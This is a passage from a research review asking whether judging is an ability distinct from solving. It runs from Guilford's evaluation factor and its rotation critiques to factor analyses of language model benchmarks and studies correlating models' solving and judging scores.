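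A more basic limitation is that Nihira included tests for six comprehension factors but for only one factor each of convergent and divergent production. The study could therefore provide some evidence on whether judging differs from understanding, but very little on whether it differs from producing an answer.

### Rotating toward a theory

Guilford's factors also depended on rotation, the step that chooses among sets of loadings that fit the data equally well. Suppose a test loads 0.5 on a comprehension factor and 0.5 on an evaluation factor, and the factors are uncorrelated. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees can change the loadings to 0.71 on evaluation and zero on comprehension. The test then looks like a pure measure of evaluation, although the two factors together explain half of its variance both before and after rotation.

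Nihira rotated the axes graphically, aiming for factors with a clearer psychological interpretation. Butler (1990), in *A confirmatory factor analysis of selected factors of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect model*, recounts that Guilford later switched to rotating the factors toward a target, the pattern of loadings that the theory predicts. Such a procedure leaves a lot of room for adjustment. One of Guilford's studies extracted 14 factors from 42 variables, which gives 91 pairs of axes that can each be rotated.

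In 1973 the psychologists John Horn and J. R. Knapp assigned tests to factors at random, treated each assignment as a theory, and rotated Guilford's own data toward it. The random theories received about as much support as Guilford's. The agreement between his predictions and his rotated loadings was therefore weak evidence for his theory, because wrong predictions would have agreed about as well.

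Butler reports that Horn and Knapp also wanted researchers to count how many of a theory's predicted loadings appeared, and how many large loadings appeared where it had predicted none. By the first count, Nihira's evaluation tests would score 11 out of 25, or 44 percent. That figure is hard to interpret without the score that random predictions would get on the same data.

Guilford replied in 1974, appealing to the larger body of his group's research, which by Butler's count included about forty analyses. Horn and Knapp titled their response *Thirty Wrongs Do Not Make a Right*. Their point seems fair, since repeating a procedure that can hardly fail adds little evidence. Guilford and Hoepfner had also said that they re-rotated some of their data to make the factors more consistent from one study to the next. Consistency is ordinarily good evidence for a factor, but it is much weaker evidence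 when the analyst has rotated the axes partly to produce it.

The experiment with random theories applies most directly to target rotation, whereas Nihira's study used the older graphic method. But an analyst who rotates axes by eye, knowing which tests should go together, has similar freedom and leaves less of a record of their choices.

### Reanalyses without rotation

Confirmatory analysis avoids this problem because the researcher fixes in advance which loadings are zero. Several researchers applied it to Guilford's data in the 1980s and got mixed results.

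In *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981), Kelderman, Mellenbergh and Elshout fitted rival factor structures to seven of Guilford's data sets. Structures with uncorrelated factors, which Guilford had assumed for most of his career, did not fit. His categories fit better when the factors could correlate, and he stopped insisting on uncorrelated factors at about this time.

*Maximum likelihood confirmatory factor-analytic investigation of factors within Guilford's structure of intellect* (1989) made a comparison similar to Horn and Knapp's, using the newer method of confirmatory factor analysis. Guilford's structure did not fit substantially better than a random set of factors or a single general factor. The tests covered cognition and the two kinds of production, so the result counts against the scheme as a whole, not against evaluation in particular.

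The most direct evidence on evaluation is more favorable to Guilford. In *Validity of Higher-Order Ability Constructs* (1985), Mace, Michael and Hocevar analyzed verbal tests of cognition and evaluation and found that the two operations were statistically separable, though Butler notes that they also found evidence for a single general factor above both.

Butler's own analysis included 13 symbolic tests that 225 high-school seniors had taken. The tests belonged to four of Guilford's factors, one of them evaluative. The RMSEA values below follow from the chi-squares that Butler reports, and lower is better:

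| Structure | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 216.88 | 65 | 0.10 |
| Four uncorrelated factors | 281.15 | 60 | 0.13 |
| Four correlated factors | 83.99 | 54 | 0.05 |
| Four factors under a general factor | 111.59 | 56 | 0.07 |
| Bifactor | 88.44 | 46 | 0.06 |

Four correlated factors fit much better than one, but this supports a separate evaluation factor less strongly than it appears to. Butler selected factors that Guilford's results had already supported, assigned the tests according to Guilford's final loadings, and then tested this arrangement on the same students' scores, so it was likely to fit well.

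The other reason is that the evaluation factor measures quick and accurate checking. Guilford and Hoepfner's recommended tests for it are Symbol Identities, searching long lists for words that contain the letter U, and marking every digit in a row that matches the first. People could differ reliably in that skill without differing in their ability to tell whether an argument is sound.

Butler also tried a structure with broad factors for the operations, contents and products themselves, but had to remove the broad evaluation factor to make the structure fit the data. However, the data included only one of Guilford's evaluation factors, so they could not have shown much about what different kinds of evaluation have in common.

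### What became of evaluation

In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the psychologist John Carroll reanalyzed more than 460 data sets, including many of Guilford's. He arranged the results in three levels, with a general factor at the top, eight broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include reasoning, acquired knowledge, memory, visual perception and speed, but not evaluation. Later researchers merged this scheme with an earlier theory by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. The resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, now the most widely used classification of human abilities, does not include evaluation as a broad ability either.

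The tests that Guilford had grouped under evaluation were later classified under different abilities. Judging whether a conclusion follows from premises counts as reasoning, and finding identical figures counts as perceptual speed. Guilford and Hoepfner themselves gave "perceptual speed" as the common name of their factor for judging figures. Humphreys (1986) places Guilford's factors at the narrow end of a hierarchy, below the primary abilities that L. L. Thurstone had proposed earlier. Some of the narrow factors could therefore be real even though no broader evaluation ability connects them.

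Guilford's original model did not predict a single evaluation ability. It treated all 120 abilities as uncorrelated, so the 24 kinds of evaluation were as independent of each other as they were of memory. Someone good at judging verbal analogies would be no more likely than anyone else to be good at judging whether a conclusion follows. In this model, "evaluation" was only a label for what people did in the tasks. Language model benchmarks that all involve judging could likewise share a label without measuring a single ability.

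### Judging ideas

Creativity research compares producing and judging more directly, because the same people can do both. In a 2008 study, the psychologist Paul Silvia asked young adults to think of creative ideas and then pick out their best ones. Their choices tended to agree with the ratings of independent judges. People more open to new experiences produced more creative ideas and were better at picking out their best, which suggests that the two skills share some sources.

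However, better production does not guarantee better selection. In 2006 Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe compared people who generated ideas alone with people who did so in a group. Those who worked alone produced more ideas, but the ideas they selected were no better. In both conditions the selected ideas were about as good as the average idea. This experiment concerns separability by intervention, since changing how people worked improved production but not selection. It does not show whether the individuals who are best at producing ideas are also best at judging them.

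### Knowing when one is right

Metacognitive accuracy is the ability to tell one's correct answers from one's mistakes. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a confidence rating after each answer. If two people both answer 70 percent of questions correctly, the one whose confidence drops more reliably on wrong answers has better metacognitive accuracy. Comparisons need to correct for accuracy on the task, because people who find a task easy also tend to notice their errors on it more easily.

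In 2020 Audrey Mazancieux and colleagues had 181 people judge their own answers on four tasks, which covered two kinds of memory, visual perception and executive function. Corrected metacognitive accuracy correlated positively across the tasks, so it seems to be at least partly general. This is probably the best human evidence for a judging ability that extends beyond one subject. But people who judge their own answers well may be no better than others at judging someone else's work.

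The relation to intelligence is clearer for metacognitive skills in a wider sense, which include planning and checking one's work. These skills overlap heavily with intelligence but also explain differences in learning that intelligence does not. In a 2006 review, Marcel Veenman and colleagues estimated that metacognitive skills alone explain 17 percent of the variance in learning, intelligence alone explains 10 percent, and the two share another 20 percent.

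### Recall and recognition

Recalling a word means producing it, while recognizing it means judging whether a given word is the right one. People usually recognize more words than they can recall, but this depends on the cues. In 1973 the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson had people study words alongside weakly related cue words. When the participants later wrote down associations to other words, they produced many of the studied words but recognized only 24 percent of these as words they had studied. When given the original cues, they recalled 63 percent of the studied words.

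The two tasks therefore work differently in at least some respects, but the same people could still be good at both. Guilford divided memory into 24 abilities, yet listed recalling words and recognizing them as tests of the same one. Nihira similarly compared two vocabulary tests, one in which students wrote a synonym or short definition and one in which they chose from several options. The scores correlated at 0.68, and both tests loaded mainly on the same comprehension factor. Nihira had introduced the written test in case multiple-choice scores partly reflected evaluation, and concluded that the two tests measured comprehension equally well.

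## The general factor in language model benchmarks

Since 2023, several groups have applied factor analysis to tables of language models' benchmark scores. Most found a general factor that explains well over half of the variation between models. These analyses can't establish whether the factor also covers judging, because the benchmarks include almost no tests of judging.

### Early analyses

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed how 29 models performed on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. An exploratory analysis that allowed factors to correlate produced three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modeling (here, predicting the next word of ordinary text). Together they explained 82 percent of the variance.

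Twenty-nine models are very few for 27 tasks, and the fit was poor (an RMSEA of 0.26 and a CFI of 0.70). A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced nearly the same three factors, so they probably didn't result from the choice of method. Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models are not monolithic. However, the factors correlated with each other at between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could be a general factor above them, which the researchers did not try to fit.

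In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human ability tests. A general factor explained about 66 percent of the variance, while in people it usually explains 40 to 50 percent.

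They had expected four narrower abilities below the general one: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialized knowledge. That structure gave negative variances, which are impossible. A single factor also fit poorly (a TLI of 0.81), although parallel analysis had suggested that one was enough. They settled on a bifactor structure with one extra factor for knowledge and reading, and let three pairs of similar tests correlate for reasons outside the factors. They chose this structure after seeing the data, and bifactor structures fit easily, so the knowledge factor needs confirmation.

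The evidence for the general factor is stronger, but the factor's size may be inflated. Nine of the 12 tests consist of questions from one benchmark, MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The three tests of specialized knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are nearly one test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their battery is narrower than a good test battery for humans and that this may have strengthened the factor.

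### Newer and larger batteries

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the exercise with 156 models and ten harder benchmarks. Parallel analysis again pointed to one factor, and this time it explained 75 percent of the variance. Every benchmark had a high loading:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Loading |
|---|---|---|
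| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.94 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves programming problems | 0.93 |
| SciCode | Writes code for scientific research | 0.92 |
| AA-LCR | Reasons over long documents | 0.88 |
| AIME 2025 | Solves competition mathematics | 0.87 |
| IFBench | Follows precise instructions | 0.86 |
| Terminal-Bench | Completes tasks on a command line | 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answers exam questions in many subjects | 0.83 |
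| τ-bench | Handles customer service requests with software tools | 0.82 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers very hard expert questions | 0.77 |

This result is more impressive than the earlier one because the tasks are more varied. Knowing science and operating a command line seem to have little in common, yet models that do well at one tend to do well at the other. The factor explains 59 percent of the variance even in Humanity's Last Exam, which has the lowest loading.

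Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, seem to reach the opposite result. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including general language understanding, comprehension of long documents, specialist knowledge, and precision. Their tasks were more varied and mostly older, and many involved summarization, paraphrase detection or sentiment classification.

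Their method also made a general factor hard to see. They kept factors whose eigenvalues exceeded 1, a rule that tends to keep too many, and required the factors to explain 85 percent of the variance. They then used a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated, which divides any general ability among the narrower factors. The eight factors are therefore compatible with a strong general factor.

When Maimon and colleagues removed 30 percent of the models at random, each of the eight factors reappeared with only a small change in direction. But when they fit the factors to 48 earlier models and applied them to newer ones, the error in reconstructing the scores rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42, so factors that describe one generation of models may describe the next less well.

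Hardy and colleagues made the most careful comparison of rival structures, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. Its six benchmarks cover instruction following, hard mathematics, graduate-level science, exam knowledge, reasoning about stories, and BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of puzzles and language tasks. Besides the usual fit indices, they checked how well each structure predicted held-out answers, using the AUC, which is the probability that a prediction ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

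| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Benchmark factors under a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

They preferred the ordinary bifactor structure. The version with correlated benchmark factors reproduced the correlations slightly better but predicted new answers much worse, which suggests it was fitting noise. The ordinary structure has a real but fairly modest advantage over a single general factor. Uncorrelated factors fit the correlations worst but predicted just as well, probably because a model's other answers on the same benchmark are enough to predict its next one, whether or not the benchmarks are related.

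### What the batteries leave out

Two other analyses mainly concern why the general factor exists. Kearns used 4,395 models and 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks to see how the factor changes over time. Only 19 of those models had complete scores on the five main benchmarks.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
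|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors, 82 percent of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66 percent, plus a knowledge factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75 percent |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | General factor plus one factor for each benchmark |
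| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Dominant factor that seems to stand in for model size |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90 percent |

None of these batteries includes a benchmark built to test how well a model assesses proposed answers. Their high loadings show that models that are good at solving one kind of problem tend to be good at solving others. They don't show whether these models also tend to be good at judging answers, because judging could have any loading from 0 to 1 on the general factor and the numbers in the table would be the same.

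Adding judging tests would not necessarily make the general factor look much weaker. Suppose ten solving tests each load 0.87 on solving ability, which is close to the average in the 156-model analysis, and three judging tests each load 0.87 on a judging ability that correlates with solving at only 0.6. Before rotation, the first factor would account for 66 percent of the variance in all 13 tests and the second for 10 percent. So a general factor as large as the one Ilić and Gignac reported could exist alongside a clearly separate judging ability. With only one judging test, there would be no second factor. The test would have a lower loading than the others (0.52), and nobody could tell whether this reflected a separate ability or a quirk of that test.

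A few tasks in these batteries come close to judging. One of the original 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, salient translation error detection, is a fairly pure form of critique in which a model reads a translation containing a mistake and identifies the kind of mistake. Kearns left it out, along with three other tasks, because the leaderboard does not report it for all models.

Several tasks in Maimon and colleagues' battery require the model to judge existing text. QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, comes about as close to judging an answer as any of them. It has the highest loading (0.92) on a factor shared with RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and a test of social bias. But MNLI and Contract-NLI, which also test whether one text follows from another, load on general language understanding instead. Judging whether a comment is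 toxic loads weakly on a third factor. Guilford's evaluation tests were similarly scattered across factors.

It isn't clear that the QNLI factor measures an ability to judge. The highest-scoring models on it include Falcon-7B-Instruct and Koala-7B, which are small, early chat models. Across 13 models, scores on this factor correlated at −0.81 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Maimon and colleagues suggest that people dislike the cautious, rigid answers of models that score well on it. The factor may also partly reflect how models respond to short yes-or-no prompts.

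BIG-Bench Hard gives a reason to doubt that scores on two tests will correlate just because both require a verdict. Several of its tasks have only two possible answers. In Sports understanding, a model decides whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and in Web of lies, it works out whether someone in a chain of claims is telling the truth. Kearns found that these two tasks correlate at only 0.11, one of the lowest figures in a table with an average of 0.64. Guessing makes two-option tests noisy, so the true correlation may be stronger, but it seems unlikely that one broad ability to give verdicts mostly determines performance on both.

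The only real judging test appears in a side analysis of embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. The leaderboard that Maimon and colleagues analyzed includes SummEval, which tests how well these models evaluate summaries. SummEval loaded on a factor of its own. A separate evaluation ability would produce this result, but so would any unusual test. The factor also changed direction by more than 70 degrees when they refit it on different subsets of models, so it deserves little weight.

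Their main analysis also relied on judging, because a language model, DeepSeek-R1, scored the answers to most of the tasks that required written output. If DeepSeek-R1's scores are biased toward a certain style, models that write in that style will score higher on all of those tasks, inflating the correlations between the tasks. Some of the apparent shared ability could then come from this bias.

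### Judging hidden in solving tests

Two kinds of problem-solving test may also measure judging, though not in isolation. The first is the multiple-choice question, which tests judging to some degree unless the model works out its own answer first and then picks the option that matches.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared the formats directly on 200 pattern puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of character strings with the last string missing. In one version the model chooses from eight options, and in the other it writes the missing string.

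| Model | Chooses correctly | Writes correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0 percent | 60.5 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0 percent | 38.5 percent |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0 percent | 55.5 percent |

The gap between choosing and producing differs across models, though it should be roughly the same for all of them if the two were one skill. GPT-5's advantage in writing could be chance, but Claude Sonnet 4's disadvantage is too large for that. However, the researchers had turned off extended reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast on these puzzles because the models kept running out of space, so the difference between models could come from reasoning before answering instead of from how well they compare options. In a separate test, turning reasoning off improved scores on the multiple-choice version, while its effect on the written version varied.

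The other kind is the long task. A model that completes an assignment on a command line will usually run its program, look at the result and decide whether it worked. Poor judgment at that stage lowers the score, so judging may account for part of Terminal-Bench's loading of 0.83. If this is common, the general factor includes some evaluation ability, and a later comparison of judging scores with general capability would make judging look less distinct than it is. None of these analyses can estimate the size of this effect.

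### What remains after the general factor

Evaluation might be a narrower ability that exists in addition to general capability, and Hardy and colleagues provide the clearest example of what such abilities look like in benchmark data. They estimated how model size and training relate to the general factor and to each benchmark's own factor, allowing for differences between the people and organizations that submitted the models.

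A tenfold increase in a model's parameters (its adjustable values) was associated with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor and almost no change on the instruction-following factor (−0.08). Models set up to use a chat template, a sign of training on instructions, scored 1.82 higher on the instruction-following factor and 0.22 lower on the general factor. They also scored 1.03 lower on the factor for reasoning about stories, although that estimate varied more between analyses.

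So an ability can be independent of general capability and still respond strongly to training. Burnell and colleagues had seen something similar in their small sample, where instruction-tuned models were better at reasoning and worse at language modeling. Evaluation could behave the same way. However, these comparisons are between existing models, which differ in many ways besides their tuning.

Krakauer makes a stronger claim, that the general factor masks groups of specialized abilities. His evidence comes from principal component analysis, which resembles factor analysis but does not first remove the variance specific to each test. After he subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24.

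The average follows almost entirely from arithmetic. When five tests count about equally toward the first component, as these did, subtracting that component leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. A model above its general level on one test has to be below it on others, so the remaining correlations must average about −1/4, whatever the tests measure. The same problem would arise in a study of judging. If researchers averaged each model's scores on one solving test and one judging test, then subtracted that average from both scores, the remainders would have a correlation of exactly −1, and the two skills would appear to be opposites.

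The pattern among the remaining correlations is more informative than their average. After Krakauer removed the first component, MATH and GPQA Diamond, which both require difficult reasoning, still had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programs) had a correlation of 0.53. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond was −0.80. When he instead removed the effect of release date, all the correlations were positive, but the first two pairs still had the strongest. This supports a distinction between hard reasoning and routine execution, at least for these 19 models.

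Test format can also produce a narrower factor. Maimon and colleagues observed that classification tasks mostly load on three of their factors and tasks with written output on three others, though difficulty and content sometimes matter more than format. This supports the concern about format, because judging tests that ask for a verdict would probably load on the classification factors.

New kinds of tests can reveal differences that standard benchmarks miss. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with a general benchmark average, but their scores on the picture version of one test, a set of pattern puzzles, correlated with it at only 0.09. Because there were only ten models, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about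 −0.57 to 0.68. This result is a reason to try tests outside the usual batteries, but it isn't evidence of a new factor.

### Families of models

All of these analyses treat each model as a separate data point, even though many leaderboard entries are near-copies of others. If a model is strong, its near-copies also score near the top of every test, which makes the correlations look more certain than they are.

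Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates in several ways, ending with 591 after excluding models of the same size with similar names. Their analysis gave very similar results on less strictly filtered samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, so near-copies seem unlikely to create the general factor. Names are a crude guide to ancestry, though, because models with quite different names can descend from the same base model.

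Hardy and colleagues found that the contributor who submitted a model explained about 9 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 4 percent for the model's architecture and 2 percent for its type of tuning. They think the contributor's effect reflects unrecorded differences in data and training methods. When they removed these influences and ranked models by the general factor, the order was broadly similar to the leaderboard's (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent.

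### Model size and release date

A more serious objection is that the general factor may measure little more than scale. Language models can differ a thousandfold in number of parameters, and human test takers don't differ in any comparable way. If larger models are better at everything, scores on all tests will correlate even if the abilities behind them have nothing else in common.

Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model to deal with this. Ordinary factor analysis estimates capabilities from the scores alone. In his version, the size of a model affects its capabilities, and the capabilities affect its scores:

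capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

score = loadings × capabilities + error

Each capability has its own weight w, so size can strongly affect one capability and barely affect another. This approach fit the BIG-Bench Hard data better than ordinary factor analysis on indices that penalize complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than a principal-components method.

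Size explains only part of the correlation between tasks. Controlling for it lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. This drop would be expected if the number of parameters explained about 31 percent of the variance in each task, and Kearns found values from 12 to 52 percent. Ilić and Gignac's data gave a similar figure. Their general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, so the two share 29 percent of their variance. The number of parameters is only a rough measure of scale because it leaves out the amount and quality of the training text. A better measure might account for more of the variance.

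Researchers should remove the effect of size if they want to know whether good solvers of a given size are also good judges, but they should leave it in if they want to know whether stronger models are generally better judges, because a general factor that comes from size is still a general factor. The answers would differ if size improved both skills and nothing else connected them. Solving and judging would then correlate strongly across all models but not at all among models of the same size.

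Release date creates a similar problem, since later models tend to be better at everything. In the data Krakauer collected, date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in each of the five main benchmarks. Removing its effect reduced the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 percent. Parallel analysis still supported exactly one component. General progress over time therefore accounts for some of the general factor, but not all of it.

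### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer also argues that the factor has begun to break up. He divided the models into four periods and analyzed four benchmarks within each:

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79 percent |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92 percent |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80 percent |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64 percent |

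The last period begins with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. Four models are too few to establish that such models have made abilities more specialized, though the idea is plausible. Even random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component that explains roughly 60 percent of the variance. Krakauer also says that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. When he instead added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component's share fell only slightly, from a peak of 95.5 percent in early 2024 to 93.3 percent at the end. Haznitrama and colleagues found a share of 75 percent with 156 models and more recent benchmarks, which also suggests that a strong general factor remains.

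Part of any decline within a period would come from restricted range, because models released within a few months of each other differ less in general ability than models released years apart.

Saturated benchmarks have the same effect. Once most models score above 90 percent, their scores have little room to differ, and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences. Suppose every model's true score on a 200-question test lies between 95 and 98 percent. The standard error of a single score is about 1.3 points, so chance could reorder much of the ranking, and the test would correlate weakly with other benchmarks.

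If a judging benchmark added to one of these batteries uses proposed answers with obvious mistakes, nearly every strong model will catch them, and the judging scores will bunch near the top. The scores would then have a low loading on the general factor, which might look like evidence of a separate ability even though the test was just too easy. A fair test needs mistakes that are hard enough to catch that the models' scores spread out.

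## Whether judging skill across models exceeds general capability

The most direct test would be to give the same language models several solving tests and several judging tests, then fit the rival factor structures to all the scores together. No published study appears to have done this. Hardy and colleagues come closest in method, but their six benchmarks contain only solving tasks. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) applies factor analysis to judging, but it examines how far a judge's overall verdicts follow from its scores on five separate criteria, not whether models that judge well also solve well. On average, those scores left about 55 percent of the variation in verdicts unexplained.

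Most of the available evidence is a correlation between one solving score and one judging score. These correlations are usually high, but several of the studies have designs that would produce a fairly high correlation even if the two abilities were distinct.

### Writing good answers and recognizing them

Liu and colleagues report the highest correlations. They gave 15 models two sets of user requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. A model's generation score was the share of requests on which GPT-4o preferred its response to one from an older model, GPT-4. Each model also chose the better response in these pairs, and its evaluation score was its agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.839 on AlpacaEval, 0.971 on Arena-Hard and 0.938 on a third set, WildBench.

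These figures depend on a filtering step. GPT-4o judged every pair twice, with the response order reversed the second time, and the researchers discarded pairs on which its verdict changed. This removed 58.3 percent of the AlpacaEval comparisons and 50.7 percent of the Arena-Hard ones. Without filtering, the correlations fall to 0.743 and 0.793.

Filtering makes sense because a verdict that depends on the order of the responses is close to random, and grading judges against random verdicts hides real differences between them. But the discarded pairs are probably also those closest in quality, where a separate judging ability would matter most. The 0.971 figure therefore describes judging on the clearer half of the cases. An overseer can't discard the other half, and *Variation in Verification* found that solving and judging are only weakly related on hard problems.

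The correlation also depends on which model sets the standard. On Arena-Hard, the correlation was about 0.9 when Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4o as the standard, and it was much lower with small models such as Llama 3 8B. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to noise, since random verdicts from the standard model would produce no correlation.

### One standard for both roles

Using GPT-4o as the standard in both roles could inflate the correlation. If GPT-4o tends to prefer long, heavily formatted answers, a model with similar training may both write and prefer such answers. It would then score well in both roles whether or not its answers and verdicts were good.

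To see how large this effect could be, suppose real ability accounts for 70 percent of the variance in each score and similarity to GPT-4o's taste accounts for the other 30 percent. If writing ability and judging ability correlate at 0.60, the scores will correlate at 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3, or 0.72. If the two abilities are unrelated, the scores will still correlate at 0.30.

Taste clearly affects how individual models rank as judges. Liu and colleagues turned the filtered Arena-Hard pairs into a judging benchmark, AlignEval, with two answer keys, one from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among 23 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks tenth with GPT-4o's key and first with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. An earlier version of GPT-4o ranks second with GPT-4o's key and is tied for seventh with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

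But taste doesn't seem to explain most of the correlation. Liu and colleagues published the 23 models' scores, which makes it possible to keep GPT-4o as the standard for generation and change the standard for evaluation:

| Standard for judging | Correlation with generation scores set by GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.96 |
| Human annotators (HelpSteer3) | 0.92 |

If GPT-4o's particular preferences were producing the correlation, changing the standard should have lowered it much more. However, GPT-4o and Claude may share some preferences, and both versions of AlignEval use pairs selected by how consistently GPT-4o judged them. The human comparison mostly avoids these problems because it uses different requests and human verdicts, although Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which annotators had a clear preference.

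### Judges that compare their own answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided the shared standard in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using questions with objectively correct answers. They tested 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model compared its own answer with an answer from one of seven other models, and the researchers scored only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right.

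| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 0.795 | 0.37 to 0.94 |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 0.708 | 0.19 to 0.92 |
| MBPP+ | Short programs | 0.899 | 0.65 to 0.97 |

The intervals, calculated from the correlations and the number of models, are wide because there are only 11 models. A more serious problem is that every pair contains the judge's own answer. If a judge always picked its own answer without reading either one, its judging accuracy would be the share of these pairs in which its own answer is right. If the other model solves half the questions, and the two models' successes are independent, this share is exactly the judge's solving accuracy. For example, a model that solves 30 percent of the questions would judge 30 percent of the pairs correctly. Across such models, the correlation between solving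 and judging accuracy would be 1, even though none of them had read the answers.

Some real judges come fairly close to always choosing their own answer. When Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86 percent of the time on MATH500 and 73 percent of the time on MMLU. Stronger solvers tended to do this more often. Chen and colleagues point out that most of the strong models' preference for their own answers is legitimate, because those answers are usually better. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B was right in about 97 percent of the scored cases in which it chose its own answer. But a judge that always chose its own answer could also reach a high figure if it solved problems much better than its rivals. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence for a shared ability than they appear.

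*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how well models judge answers from different sources. Among 21 models that had received further training after learning to predict text, better solvers were better at verifying their own answers, answers from their model family and answers from other families. The paper measured verification with the F1 score, which is high when a judge accepts most of the correct answers and few wrong ones. This score rose most steeply with solving accuracy when models checked their own answers, and least steeply when they checked answers from other families. So the source of the answers seems to account for some of the relation between solving and verifying, but not all of it.

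Using the same questions to test both solving and judging can inflate the correlation between the two skills, even when the models didn't write the answers they judge. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), models were 34 to 46 percentage points better at finding the first wrong step in a solution when they had solved the problem themselves.

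### Solving and judging in JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, built a judging test from hard questions on which GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers. Each of the 350 items pairs a right answer with a wrong one, both by GPT-4o, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. They also asked four models to solve the questions themselves. The scores are percentages:

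| Model | Solves, all | Judges, all | Solves, mathematics | Judges, mathematics | Solves, coding | Judges, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that models' skill at judging is highly correlated with their skill at solving. The overall scores correlate at 0.99, but with only four models, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.5. Both tests also use the same questions, as before.

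The similarity in level is partly a coincidence. All four models score 5 to 27 points higher at judging than at solving in mathematics, but 14 to 38 points lower in coding, and these gaps largely cancel out in the overall scores. The scoring also makes judging look harder than it would on an ordinary two-option test, because a judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its verdicts conflict. Tossing a coin for each verdict would earn 25 percent, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's 26.2 percent in coding may be little better than guessing.

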